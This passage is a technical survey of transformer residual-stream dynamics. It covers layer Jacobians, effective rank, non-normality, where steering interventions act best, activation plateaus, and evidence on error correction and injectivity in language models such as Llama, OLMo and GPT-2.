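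Three solvers with smaller numerical error brought accuracy back to slightly below the original level. These differences are too small to be reliable, but applying the solvers to each of the four layers separately caused a larger drop, to between 54.0% and 54.4%, compared with 56.3% for half-sized steps.

Half-sized steps move the result part of the way from an Euler step to the exact solution. If this helps but moving even closer to the exact solution hurts, the benefit probably doesn't come from following a flow more accurately. Chen and colleagues conclude that the block they modified "is not a smooth ODE".

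Applying half-sized steps to the whole network as one function sharply reduced accuracy, to 27.8%. This is weak evidence about whether the layers follow a smooth path, because the test relies on the same function applying at every depth, while a flow can change gradually from the first layer to the last.

Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic System Inspired Continuous Large Language Model for AI4Science Tasks*, got much larger gains by changing the solver and then retraining. Their system, Continuum-LM, starts from the weights of Qwen3 models with 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters. It treats each attention block and each MLP as a separate differential equation and solves it with two midpoint steps, which takes four evaluations of the block instead of one.

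The researchers then trained all the parameters for 100,000 steps on about 20 billion tokens. Next, they froze these weights and trained small additional matrices for each of eight scientific tasks, such as predicting the products of chemical reactions. The smaller model's average exact-match accuracy was 17.8%, compared with 10.1% for plain Qwen3 of the same size. The larger model's was 24.3%, compared with 13.4% for plain Qwen3 of that size.

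These gains don't show that Qwen3 was following a flow before the conversion. Any residual block can serve as the rate of change in its own differential equation, and Continuum-LM doesn't require neighbouring blocks to be similar. Fan and colleagues call the result "piecewise continuous". Retraining also let the weights adapt to the new solver, much as the neural ODEs of Ott and colleagues adapted to whichever solver they were trained with.

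The comparison with plain Qwen3 doesn't isolate the solver's effect either. According to the paper, the plain models had the same task-specific training, but it doesn't mention them having the further training on 20 billion tokens. The plain models also used a quarter as many block evaluations.

A better control was a recurrent model that started from the same Qwen3-0.6B weights, had the same further training and also evaluated each block four times. It reached 12.0%, compared with 17.8% for Continuum-LM. This suggests that a numerical solver is a good way to organise repeated computation in a model trained to use it. The solver may disturb the original computation less than repeating full-sized updates does. Chen and colleagues found that repeating full-sized updates harms models that have not been retrained.

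To learn about the original model, we would have to compare its loss before and immediately after the change of solver. In their closest experiment, Fan and colleagues rescaled the weights of one layer at a time in the converted model, before any retraining. The loss was usually lowest near the original scale. This makes the old weights a sensible starting point for retraining, but the original scale could be the best one even if the conversion had considerably increased the loss.

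### Moving an intervention to a neighbouring layer

The prediction that intervening at either of two neighbouring layers has nearly the same effect depends mainly on the layer in between barely changing the steering vector $v$. The measured angles show how far a layer moves the state, but not how strongly the layer responds to $v$, so they support this prediction only indirectly. Measurements of layer Jacobians test the prediction more directly.

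To study factual recall, Liu and colleagues gave the 36-layer model Pythia-12B the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should continue with "Seattle". They added noise to the input vectors for the landmark's name, then restored one token's original vector after one layer and recorded the probability of "Seattle". In an earlier group of layers, restoring the vector for any of the landmark's tokens brought much of the probability back. In a later group, restoring the vector for "downtown" did so instead.

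Within each group, the effect varied from layer to layer without a clear trend. The researchers take this as a sign that many layers hold noisy copies of the same knowledge. The residual connection offers a simpler explanation for why restoring a vector works at so many layers, because a vector restored after layer 10 is still mostly present after layer 11.

The boundary between the groups matters more for choosing where to intervene. Once attention has carried information from the corrupted name to "downtown", repairing the name may come too late to correct the output. Moving a patch by one layer within a group may therefore change little, while moving it across the boundary can require patching a different token.

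The stronger prediction, that an intervention's effect varies smoothly with the layer, has less support. Without depth smoothness, the effect can go up and down irregularly even if each change is small. The irregularity could also make moving an intervention many layers less harmful. If each layer alters $v$ by 10% of its length, moving the intervention nine layers alters it by about 90% when the changes all point the same way, but only about 30% when they point in unrelated directions.

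When an intervention works at one layer of a model, the same fraction of the total depth is a better first guess for where to apply it in a deeper model than the same layer number. Liu and colleagues compared their result with published results for models of 28, 44 and 48 layers, and found that the two groups of layers covered roughly the same fractions of the depth in each model.

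## How much trained layers stretch and rotate perturbations

What happens to a small edit depends on the layer Jacobians, whether or not a language model's layers follow a smooth path. In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) computed these matrices for every layer of three open models. Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B have 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers per token, and Gemma 4 E4B has 42 layers and 2,560 numbers. Fernando and Guitchounts ran 1,000 Wikipedia passages through each model, took the last token's vector before each layer, and differentiated the layer at that point. They repeated this for OLMo with its random weights from before training, to separate the effects of training from those of the architecture.

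The researchers computed each Jacobian for a single token, passing its vector from a full passage through a copy of the layer with no other tokens present. Attention therefore gave the token a weight of 1, whatever the attention scores were. In a real prompt, a token also attends to other tokens, and editing its vector changes how it divides its attention. The Jacobians omit this change and overstate how much of a token's own vector attention passes back to it. This makes them a better guide to the MLPs than to attention, and they don't show how an edit spreads to other tokens.

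### From redirection to near symmetry

To measure how a layer redirects perturbations, Fernando and Guitchounts compared the 64 input directions that the layer stretches most with the 64 output directions to which it maps them. The overlap between the two sets, called self-alignment, is 1 for a symmetric matrix and averages about 0.016 for unrelated directions in 4,096 dimensions.

| Model | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
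|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, untrained | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| OLMo, trained | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| Llama | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| Gemma | 0.005 | 0.06 | 0.66 |

The researchers describe early layers as dominated by rotation and late layers as nearly symmetric. "Rotation" is a loose term here, because a pure rotation doesn't stretch anything. Low self-alignment means a layer responds most to one set of directions and writes its response into another. An edit at an early layer can therefore come out pointing in a quite different direction.

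The researchers also found that about 98% of eigenvalues come in complex pairs, which combine rotation with growth or decay. We can infer little from this about what a model has learned, because a matrix of the same size filled with independent, normally distributed random numbers has only about 51 real eigenvalues on average, which makes almost 99% of its eigenvalues complex. The size of the imaginary parts is more informative, because in untrained OLMo they are close to zero in every layer but the first, and they grow during training.

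The symmetry of the late layers comes mainly from the residual connection. When the researchers subtracted the identity matrix from each Jacobian, leaving $R_l=J_l-I$, self-alignment in Llama stayed below about 0.20 at every depth. So even late in the model, the blocks write to different directions from those they read. In untrained OLMo, the blocks have so little effect that nearly every Jacobian is close to the identity, which is symmetric. Training lowered their self-alignment at all depths, most in the middle layers.

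### Whether the steps are small

If layers take small steps, $R_l$ should be small compared with the identity. Fernando and Guitchounts measured the size of a matrix by its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. In Llama, the ratio $\|R_l\|/\|J_l\|$ fell with depth from 0.963 to 0.518.

If the diagonal entries of $R_l$ average to zero, a ratio of $r$ means that the block's response to a perturbation in a random direction is about $r/\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times as long as the perturbation. That gives 3.6 at the high end and 0.61 at the low end. Whatever the diagonal entries average to, the response must be at least $r/(1+r)$ times as long, which gives 0.49 and 0.34 respectively. Even Llama's late layers therefore change a random perturbation by at least a third of its length, and probably by more than half, which is hard to reconcile with small steps.

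A residual stream that grows with depth could explain the fall in the ratio, because normalisation would then make each block less sensitive to a perturbation of fixed size. Late layers may be closer to small steps for this reason, even if training does not tend to make them follow a flow.

A layer's condition number, the ratio of its largest stretch factor to its smallest, is further evidence against small steps. It was around a million in Llama's early layers, between 100 and 1,000 in the middle and at least 100,000 in the late layers. If the Lipschitz constant of the update were 0.5, the condition number couldn't exceed 3. A condition number of 100 requires a constant of at least 0.98. The guarantee that residual layers never nearly erase a perturbation is therefore almost useless here, since a single layer can nearly erase perturbations in some directions.

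### A few directions dominate the whole stack

For each layer, Fernando and Guitchounts next multiplied the Jacobians from that layer to the end of the model and computed the effective rank of the product. A matrix that stretches $n$ directions equally and erases the rest has an effective rank of $n$. In Llama, the effective rank fell from about 436 for the last layer alone to 6.7 for the product of all layers. In Gemma, it was 5.9 for the product of all 42 layers.

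Training caused much of this collapse. OLMo's whole stack had an effective rank of 326 before training and about 42 after. The true difference is probably larger, because the calculation kept only 512 directions when multiplying OLMo's Jacobians. The same limit applied to Llama, so its effective rank of 436 was also close to the maximum.

A low effective rank means that a few directions come out much longer than the others. If a network stretched one of 4,096 directions a hundredfold and left the rest unchanged, its effective rank would be only about 20, although it would have lost nothing. Effective rank therefore doesn't establish the researchers' conclusion that only about seven of Llama's 4,096 input directions survive to the end.

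This still strongly constrains the effects of steering vectors added at an early layer. Two unrelated vectors will usually change the final activations mostly along the same few output directions, because even a small component along a heavily stretched input direction can grow to dominate. The exceptions are vectors with almost no component along those input directions. Their effect may be comparatively small but still matter for the output, since the next-token scores don't necessarily depend most on the directions that grow most.

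Averaging may account for some of the collapse. Fernando and Guitchounts calculated eigenvalues and self-alignment from Jacobians averaged over the passages, and the test of non-normality described below multiplies these averages. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, warn that an average Jacobian can behave very differently from every Jacobian that went into it. For example, suppose a layer turns a perturbation 60 degrees left on one passage and 60 degrees right on another. The average matrix halves the perturbation's length without turning it, although the layer doesn't shrink it on either passage.

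Ostrow and colleagues show that the length of the average matrix's response to a direction equals the average length of the individual matrices' responses, multiplied by factors between 0 and 1 that measure how consistent those responses are. Averaging therefore favours directions that a model transforms the same way on every passage. It could also exaggerate the symmetry of late layers, because the identity is the same on every passage while the block's contribution varies.

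Averaging probably explains only part of the collapse. Fernando and Guitchounts cite work by James Golden, who froze the nonlinear parts of Llama 3.2 3B at the values they took for a given input. By a related measure, the resulting matrices had a rank of only about 1 to 3. These matrices reproduce the model's output but are not its derivatives, so they don't directly measure its sensitivity to edits.

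### Removing non-normality from the layers

Stretching by a few large eigenvalues could produce a low effective rank, but so could non-normality. To separate the two, Fernando and Guitchounts used the Schur decomposition

$$J_l = Q_l(\Lambda_l+N_l)Q_l^*.$$

$Q_l$ switches to a new set of perpendicular axes, $\Lambda_l$ is a diagonal matrix of eigenvalues, and $N_l$ has nonzero entries only above the diagonal. The earlier two-variable example with eigenvalues $-1$ and $-2$ is already in this form, and the only nonzero entry of its $N$ is the coupling of 10 that caused the temporary growth. In Llama, $N_l$ accounted for 0.91 of the Jacobian's Frobenius norm in the early layers and 0.47 in the late ones.

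The researchers multiplied $N_l$ by a factor $c$ in every layer and left the eigenvalues and axes unchanged. Setting $c=0$ makes each layer normal, $c=1$ leaves it as it was, and $c=2$ doubles the non-normal part. This gave the following effective ranks for the whole stack:

| Model | $c=0$ | $c=1$ | $c=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 45.4 | 7.1 | 2.5 |
| OLMo, trained | 314 | 55.5 | 12.4 |
| Gemma | 39.3 | 5.9 | 1.6 |

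In the trained models, non-normality also increased the overall size of the product by several orders of magnitude. In untrained OLMo, changing $c$ had almost no effect on effective rank.

The amount of non-normality alone doesn't explain the result. Replacing each $N_l$ with a random matrix of the same Frobenius norm raised the effective rank to 216 in Llama and 349 in OLMo. Another control kept $\Lambda_l$ and $N_l$ but gave each layer random axes, and the effective rank was 16.5 in Llama but 305 in OLMo. OLMo's collapse evidently depends on how the axes of different layers are oriented relative to each other, while Llama's depends on this much less.

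This is good evidence that learned non-normality contributes to the collapse, but the claim that removing it "largely dissolves" the bottleneck is too strong for Llama and Gemma. With every layer made normal, their effective ranks were still only about 1% of the maximum. The decomposition also depends on how the eigenvalues are ordered. In the two-variable example, setting $c=0$ makes the first coordinate decay at rate 1 with one order and at a rate close to 2 with the other. The exact size of the recovery, from 7.1 to 45.4, therefore depends partly on the chosen order, which is not a property of the model.

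Fernando and Guitchounts also looked at which coordinates of the stream a layer responds to most. They grouped coordinates whose values varied together across passages, then compared coordinates linked to several groups with those linked mainly to one. In trained OLMo, 24 of the 32 layers responded more strongly to changes in coordinates linked to several groups, while none did in the untrained model. Gemma had 4 layers with this pattern and 13 with the opposite one. The effect is modest, about a quarter of a standard deviation in OLMo, and it depends on the grouping method. With another method, only 4 of OLMo's layers showed it clearly.

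### Why growth per layer overestimates total growth

Farid measured how stretching changes during training in two small Pythia models, using eight 16-token prompts. The Jacobians covered all 16 tokens together, so they included the effects of attention between tokens.

For each layer, Farid took the logarithm of the largest stretch factor and subtracted the logarithm of the stream's growth. The whole-stack exponent, which omits this subtraction, is the finite-time Lyapunov exponent of the entire model. Coherence compares the stack's total logarithmic growth with the sum of the layers' largest logarithmic growths. It is 1 if each layer's most stretched perturbation leaves that layer in exactly the direction the next layer stretches most.

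| Measure, before → after training | Pythia-70M (6 layers) | Pythia-160M (12 layers) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean layer exponent, relative to the stream | 0.75 → 2.32 | 0.59 → 2.17 |
| Whole-stack exponent, per layer | 0.87 → about 1.1 | 0.45 → 0.58 |
| Coherence | 0.67 → 0.36 | 0.52 → 0.22 |

As Pythia-70M trained, the amount the average layer stretched its most sensitive direction rose from about twice the growth of the residual stream to about ten times that growth. The exponent for the whole stack hardly changed after step 4,000 of 143,000, although individual layers kept becoming more sensitive.

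The full stack stretches perturbations far less than the largest stretch factors of its individual layers would suggest. An exponent of 0.58 over 12 layers means that the most stretched perturbation grows about 1,000-fold. Multiplying the largest stretch factors of the 12 layers gives an upper limit of roughly 50 trillion, which is far too loose to predict what an intervention will do.

This kind of overestimate arises easily in high dimensions. Suppose that each of 24 layers stretches one randomly chosen direction tenfold and leaves all perpendicular directions unchanged. In 4,096 dimensions, these stretched directions are almost perpendicular to one another. A perturbation along the first layer's stretched direction therefore grows tenfold in that layer but only about 1% in each later one. It ends up about 13 times its original length, while the product of the layers' largest stretch factors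 is $10^{24}$.

Fernando and Guitchounts found little alignment between the layers of their larger models too. They measured the overlap between the 64 main output directions of one layer and the 64 main input directions of the next. The overlap was at chance in Llama, below chance in Gemma and twice chance in trained OLMo. This is consistent with the fall in effective rank, because once an early layer has stretched a perturbation, the residual connection carries it through later layers even if they don't stretch it again.

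Farid's figures also imply that the stream grew roughly a hundredfold in Pythia-70M and a few hundredfold in Pythia-160M. Relative to the stream, the most stretched perturbation therefore grew by perhaps a factor of ten or less, which is no more than it grew before training. This estimate is rough because the published figures are rounded and a few very large token vectors may dominate the stream's length. But it suggests that even the most stretched perturbation can grow a thousandfold in length without growing much relative to the stream, and the relative size is what matters to the next block.

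In *MSign*, Ren, Ding and colleagues (2026) monitored a language model with 5 million parameters whose training failed. Before the gradients exploded, the weight matrices concentrated their effect in fewer directions, and the output direction that each layer stretched most became better aligned with the input direction that the next layer stretched most.

If two layers with alignment $a$ can each stretch some perturbation by a factor of at least $M$, then together they can stretch some perturbation by at least $aM^2$. With $M=10$, this lower bound is 100 for perfect alignment and 2 for an alignment of 0.02. Ren and colleagues extend the formula to $(aM)^L/a$ for $L$ layers. The extended bound can fail for three or more layers, because contributions from less stretched directions may cancel the main one, but it closely followed the gradients in their experiment. The contrast with Farid's results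 suggests that poor alignment helps keep a network of sensitive layers stable.

### Coupled layers that do not compound

Aubry, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Block Coupling and its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs*, reported that the Jacobians of different layers become more alike, or coupled, during training. They studied more than 30 language models and found the strongest coupling between neighbouring layers. Models with more coupling scored better on standard tests, and coupling accounted for about 80% of the variation in scores. This correlation may reflect better training, since coupling and scores both increase as training proceeds.

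The finding seems to conflict with the low alignment that Farid and Fernando and Guitchounts measured, but the quantities are different:

| Source | Matrix | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aubry and colleagues | $R_l$ | Inputs with inputs and outputs with outputs, across layers | Rises with training |
| Fernando and Guitchounts | $J_l$ | One layer's outputs with the next layer's inputs | Near chance in Llama and Gemma, twice chance in OLMo |
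| Fernando and Guitchounts | $R_l$ | One layer's outputs with the next layer's inputs | Near chance in Llama, up to 3.8 times chance in OLMo |
| Farid | $J_l$ | Growth of the stack with growth of its layers | Coherence falls with training |
| Ren and colleagues | $J_l$ | One layer's top output with the next layer's top input | Rises before training fails |

Layers can be perfectly coupled in the sense of Aubry and colleagues without compounding each other's stretching. Suppose every block reads the first coordinate and adds it to the second. All layers then have the same input direction and the same output direction, but no block reads the coordinate that the others change. After 24 layers, the perturbation $(1,0)$ becomes $(1,24)$. If every block instead read the first coordinate and added it back to the first, the perturbation would double at each layer and grow almost 17 million-fold.

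To derive exponential growth from coupling, Aubry and colleagues must also assume that each block writes to the directions it reads. The low self-alignment of $R_l$ in Llama suggests that this assumption is far from true for Llama. They found that token vectors grow roughly exponentially with depth in most trained models, but this can happen without every perturbation growing exponentially.

Of these measurements, coupling is the most relevant to depth smoothness, because it compares neighbouring layers with each other instead of measuring their combined effect. Coupling is some evidence that neighbouring layers respond similarly to small changes, at least in their most sensitive directions. Their updates can still point in unrelated directions, as Liu and colleagues found, because functions with similar derivatives can have different values.

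### Attention that pulls tokens together

A theory of attention by Borjan Geshkovski and colleagues predicts contraction instead of growth. Its simplest version has no MLPs and replaces the learned matrices inside attention with the identity. Each token is a point on a sphere, and attention moves it towards a weighted average of all the tokens, with more weight on nearby ones. The tokens form clusters, which usually merge into one given enough depth.

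Once the tokens are close together, a small displacement $\delta_i$ of token $i$ follows

$$\frac{d\delta_i}{dt} = \bar\delta-\delta_i,$$

where $\bar\delta$ is the average displacement of all tokens. Differences between the tokens' displacements decay, but the average remains. An edit to one of 16 tokens would therefore end up spread evenly over all of them, with a sixteenth of its original length on each and a quarter of it in total.

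To test the clustering, Farid scaled every token's vector in GPT-2 to length 1 and measured the length of their average, which is 1 when all vectors point the same way. With random weights, the length rose from 0.19 to 0.80 over the model's 12 layers, as the theory predicts. In the trained model, the length started at 0.81 and stayed between 0.76 and 0.87. Farid suggests that the learned attention matrices and the MLPs may counteract the clustering, but hasn't tested this.

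The test is more informative about token vectors than about perturbations, because a large component shared by all tokens would keep their average long however the differences between them changed. The Pythia measurements are more direct. A model that stretches one perturbation 1,000-fold can't be contracting all of them, although it may still shrink most others relative to the residual stream.

### Which components amplify perturbations

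Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, measured the parts of each layer separately in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The MLPs stretched at least one direction at every layer, and on average they amplified a random perturbation in all but the first few layers. Their amplification increased towards the end of the model. The larger Phi-4-mini showed the same pattern.

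An edit changes attention's output both by changing the vectors that attention averages and by changing the weights in that average. Jaca and colleagues found that attention rarely settled on a single token, so the weights could still change. Attention's largest stretch factor was above 1 at every layer and grew roughly with the square root of the number of tokens.

Copying alone could produce this growth. If 100 later tokens each receive a full copy of one token's perturbation, the total length across those tokens is ten times that of the original, even though each copy is no longer than the original. Fernando and Guitchounts' single-token Jacobians exclude such copying, and Farid's 16-token prompts may greatly understate it for long documents.

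Normalisation counteracts the amplification. Suppose the stream is so large that normalisation divides a perturbation by 20, and an MLP then stretches the result fivefold. The MLP adds a response only a quarter as long as the original perturbation. A component can therefore have a stretch factor well above 1 and still contribute little to the layer Jacobian.

### The range in which layers respond linearly

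Jaca and colleagues also followed small perturbations of one token through the whole model. The perturbations grew rapidly in the first few layers, stayed roughly constant in length through the middle layers and shrank in the last ones. In the middle layers, their length was proportional to the initial length raised to the power $0.993\pm0.007$, so doubling a perturbation at the start almost exactly doubled its length there. This is very close to the exponent of 1 that multiplying Jacobians predicts.

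For very small perturbations, the effect levelled off at about 0.0005, the spacing between neighbouring numbers in the model's 16-bit arithmetic. Below that size, the experiment measured rounding errors more than the perturbation.

Rounding can also hide differences between directions. In *Numerical Instability and Chaos* (2026), perturbations of size 0.1 grew at different rates, broadly in the order that the singular values predicted. Microscopic perturbations grew at similar rates in strongly stretched, weakly stretched and random directions. This is plausible because rounding scatters a tiny perturbation over many directions, some of which later layers stretch strongly. Tests of Jacobian predictions on real models therefore need edits large enough to outweigh rounding. Steering vectors are easily large enough, but they can be so large that the layers no longer respond in proportion to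 them.

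## Small perturbations that leave the output unchanged

Layers that respond in proportion to tiny perturbations can respond very unevenly to larger ones. In a trained language model, an edit to the residual stream can often grow to a sizeable fraction of the stream's norm with little effect on the output, then change the output abruptly as it grows further. Researchers call the region of little change around a natural activation an activation plateau.

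### Plateaus in GPT-2

In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) ran 10-token passages of web text through GPT-2 small and edited the last token's vector just before the second layer. In one set of experiments, they rotated the vector towards a chosen direction while keeping its length fixed. They measured the effect mainly by the KL divergence between the next-token probabilities with and without the edit, which is zero if the two are identical.

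Rotating a natural activation barely changed the KL divergence until the angle reached about 40 degrees, where the perturbation is 68% as long as the activation. Rotating random vectors with the same mean and covariance as natural activations began to change the output immediately.

*Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) found that natural and covariance-matched random directions had nearly the same average effect when each direction was the difference between two unrelated activations. The initial plateau remained with these directions. In an earlier comparison, moving towards another natural activation had changed the output sooner than moving towards a random one. But each direction in that comparison was the target minus the original activation, so moving along it also removed part of the original.

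### Stable regions in larger models

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, studied OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They took the last token's vector after the first layer on two different prompts, $A$ on the first and $B$ on the second. In the run on the first prompt, they replaced $A$ with $A+\alpha(B-A)$ for 50 values of $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, and measured how far this moved the token's vector after the last layer.

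The researchers interpolated between activations for 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts from English books. In trained models, the final vector typically changed little near either end of the interpolation and jumped in between. In models with random weights, it changed at a nearly constant rate. The jump became steeper during training and was steeper in larger models. The researchers concluded that training divides activation space into stable regions with increasingly sharp boundaries.

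These regions seem to reflect differences in meaning. In the smallest Qwen2 model, changing the last word of "The house at the end of the street was very" to "in" produced a sharp jump in the output. Changing "a cloud of mist" to "a cloud of dust" in another sentence produced a steady change. The contrast was weaker in larger Qwen2 models, perhaps because they distinguish similar prompts more finely. Janiak and colleagues saw similar regions in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma.

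Plateaus appear to build up over many layers. *Activation Plateaus in Residual Networks* (Nonaka, 2026) reviews experiments on GPT-2 in which plateaus grew more pronounced as more layers separated the edit from the measurement, and MLPs contributed more than attention. In a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model, Janiak and colleagues found a smoother jump when they interpolated after the seventh layer instead of the first.

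### Activations that only look natural

If plateaus depend on an activation being natural, artificial activations made of the right components might have them too. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, built such activations with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks an activation down into a few directions from a large learned dictionary. They replaced each direction active in a natural activation with another that was active about equally often, and gave the replacement the same strength.

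The resulting activations had the weakest plateaus of any type tested, including random vectors. Also matching how similar the directions were to one another strengthened the plateaus to roughly the level of those around random vectors, but they were still much weaker than those around natural activations. Natural activations evidently have some structure that an arbitrary collection of plausible parts lacks.

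In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) moved the input to a few layers of Llama, OLMo and Qwen models around a circle passing through the directions of two activations, and measured how fast the layers' output changed with the angle. Natural activations were in separate regions of low sensitivity, with a peak between them. Random activations with the same mean and covariance also had low sensitivity, but usually shared one region. Given one natural pair and one random pair, peak height alone would identify the natural pair 94% to 98% of the time, depending on the model.

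The paper describes these regions as attracting basins, but being less sensitive than their surroundings does not show that they are attracting. A perturbation could still grow there, only more slowly than elsewhere. Testing for attraction requires following a perturbation from layer to layer.

### Why one Jacobian misses the boundary

Let $F$ be the map from the edited state to the final state, and $P(x)$ the propagator for a run that starts from $x$. The exact effect of an edit $\delta$ is

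$$F(h+\delta)-F(h)=\int_0^1 P(h+s\delta)\,\delta\,ds.$$

A linear prediction replaces every propagator in this integral with $P(h)$, the one at the starting point. On a plateau, $P(h)$ gives a small response to a perturbation in the direction of the edit. If the edit crosses a boundary, most of its effect comes from propagators further along the path, which can't be inferred from $P(h)$.

The equation $dx/dt=x-x^3$ shows this in one dimension. States that start above 0 move towards 1, and states that start below 0 move towards $-1$. Suppose the unedited run starts at 1 and the intervention subtracts $\alpha$. By $t=3$, the effects are as follows:

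| Strength $\alpha$ | Change predicted from the starting point | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0012 | 0.0037 |
| 0.9 | 0.0022 | 0.10 |
| 1.0 | 0.0025 | 1.00 |
| 1.1 | 0.0027 | 1.90 |
| 1.5 | 0.0037 | 2.00 |

The flow shrinks a small perturbation at 1 to 0.0025 times its length but stretches one at 0 to about 20 times its length. At $\alpha=1.1$, the linear prediction is about 700 times too small.

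The steep boundary is compatible with a finite Lipschitz constant. For states between $-1$ and 1, $K=2$, so Grönwall's inequality allows differences to grow by a factor of up to $e^6\approx403$, far more than the actual twentyfold growth. A deep network can also produce a sharp jump without unusually sensitive layers. If 80% of the change in the final state happens over 10% of the interpolation, the network must stretch differences there eight times as much as on average. Over 24 layers, that requires only 9% more stretching per layer.

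### Low sensitivity is not zero sensitivity

The prediction that small effects scale with strength held in tests on three language models, although plateaus may seem to contradict it. Luick (2024), in *Universal Response and Emergence of Induction in LLMs*, shrank one token's input vector by a fraction $\varepsilon$ in Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B and GPT-2-XL. When $\varepsilon$ was below about 0.1, doubling it doubled the change in the residual stream. In Gemma, where Luick checked the intermediate layers, this held at every layer.

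The test used repeated sequences of random tokens instead of ordinary text, and it only changed a vector's length, which is a mild edit because of normalisation. But the result fits what Giglemiani and colleagues saw in GPT-2, where the distance between the edited and unedited final states rose gently before the jump. The response near a natural activation can therefore be weak and proportional to the edit.

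Some measures make this slope look flat. Luick also measured one minus the cosine of the angle between the edited and unedited states, which grew with the square of $\varepsilon$. On such a measure, an edit at a tenth of full strength appears to have only a hundredth of the full effect, even if the network is exactly linear.

### Softmax and normalisation

KL divergence also grows with the square of a small change in the scores. Suppose a model chooses between two words, and an intervention moves the difference between their scores steadily from 5 to $-5$. The favoured word's probability, which the softmax function computes from the scores, hardly changes at first. The KL divergence reaches only 2% of its final value after 30% of the intervention, and 13% halfway through. A plot of the divergence would show a plateau followed by a steep rise, although the score difference changes at a constant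 rate.

Giglemiani and colleagues observed this effect in GPT-2. When they perturbed the activations after the last layer, just before the model computes its scores, the KL divergence still followed a step-like curve. The original GPT-2 plots therefore probably exaggerate the plateaus. But softmax cannot explain the jumps Janiak and colleagues found, because they measured the final state before the model computed any probabilities.

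Normalisation can also make an interpolation uneven. Halfway between two perpendicular vectors of equal length, the interpolated vector is 29% shorter than either, and its direction turns twice as fast as at the ends. This produces a mild version of the same curve. But models with random weights also normalise their activations, and their curves were nearly straight. Normalisation may contribute to the jumps, but most of their sharpness must come from something learned in training.

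Continuity doesn't explain this sharpness either. Nonaka defines a plateau as the connected region around an activation where the output stays within a chosen distance $r$ of the original. Every continuous network has such regions, including an untrained one. The notable finding is that they are large around natural activations in trained models.

### The error-correction hypothesis

Heimersheim and Mendel were testing a more specific idea. Many researchers think that language models represent more features than they have dimensions by using directions that are not quite perpendicular. Each active feature then adds a little noise to many others, so a model that computes with these features may need to suppress signals below a threshold. A random perturbation would spread over many features without pushing any of them past the threshold, which would create a plateau.

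The hypothesis predicts that an edit along one feature should affect the output more than an equally long edit split between two features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this by combining pairs of directions. They recorded when the change in a late layer passed a threshold, and fitted the formula

$$\left(\frac{x_1}{a_1}\right)^p+\left(\frac{x_2}{a_2}\right)^p=1.$$

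Here $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the amounts of each direction at the threshold, and $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the amounts needed to reach it with one direction alone. A linear network gives $p=2$ if the two directions have perpendicular effects on the late layer. A larger $p$ means a mixture has to be longer to have the same effect.

| Directions tested in Gemma-2-9B | Mean $p$ |
|---|---|
| Contrasts in meaning, such as "he" and "she" | 2.42 |
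| Sparse-autoencoder directions | 2.28 |
| Directions chosen to have a large effect | 2.21 |
| Averaged differences between random natural activations | 2.05 |
| Directions of greatest variation | 2.03 |
| Random directions | 2.03 |

The result for contrasts in meaning held in five other models. Partial cancellation between two effects could raise $p$ for an individual pair, but it could do the same for the control directions, whose average $p$ was close to 2. This is good evidence that the models treat some meaningful directions differently from their mixtures.

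The difference is small, though. With $p=2.42$, an equal mixture of two equally effective directions needs to be only about 6% longer than either direction alone to have the same effect. The true difference could be larger, because the tested directions may only approximate the model's features. In a toy network with known features, $p$ was between 3 and 3.4 for the features' own directions, but between 2.3 and 2.6 for directions with a cosine of about 0.8 to them.

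Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim acknowledge that plateaus could instead reflect a general robustness learned in training, or a tendency to return activations to a curved surface where natural activations lie. Their preliminary attempts to find features by searching for high values of $p$ also found directions that didn't behave like features. The evidence that the model treats certain directions specially is therefore stronger than the evidence that this treatment causes plateaus.

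Another possible cause of plateaus is that layers undo each other's updates. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that neighbouring layers' updates partly oppose each other in five of seven model families, with an average cosine of about $-0.2$. If the updates are equally long, the second removes about a fifth of the first. The two exceptions were GPT-2 and Phi, which have plateaus, so opposition between neighbouring layers is evidently not necessary for plateaus. The effect was present in Gemma, where Janiak and colleagues did not find stable regions, but the contrast with GPT-2 and Phi isn't clean because Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim did find plateaus in a Gemma model.

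### States that come close but do not merge

Plateaus are compatible with the prediction that an invertible flow never erases a perturbation, because a flow can produce a plateau by strong compression alone. In the one-dimensional example, runs that start at 1 and 0.5 end only 0.0037 apart, but they never meet. At its strongest, the flow multiplies a perturbation by $e^{-6}\approx0.0025$, the smallest factor that the reversed Grönwall inequality allows.

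The readout can also remove a difference that the layers don't compress, as when an edit only lengthens the final state. Unchanged predictions therefore don't show that an edit has faded. In the interpolation experiments, though, the final state itself barely changed near the ends of the interpolation, so the readout can't be the only reason the output stayed the same.

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that different prompts almost surely give different final states for the last token, under standard assumptions about random initial weights, smooth activation functions and training by gradient descent. They also compared the states for 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no matches. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between any two states was 0.001 after the first layer and 0.620 after the last.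 These are absolute distances, so the increase may partly reflect growth in the norm of the residual stream.

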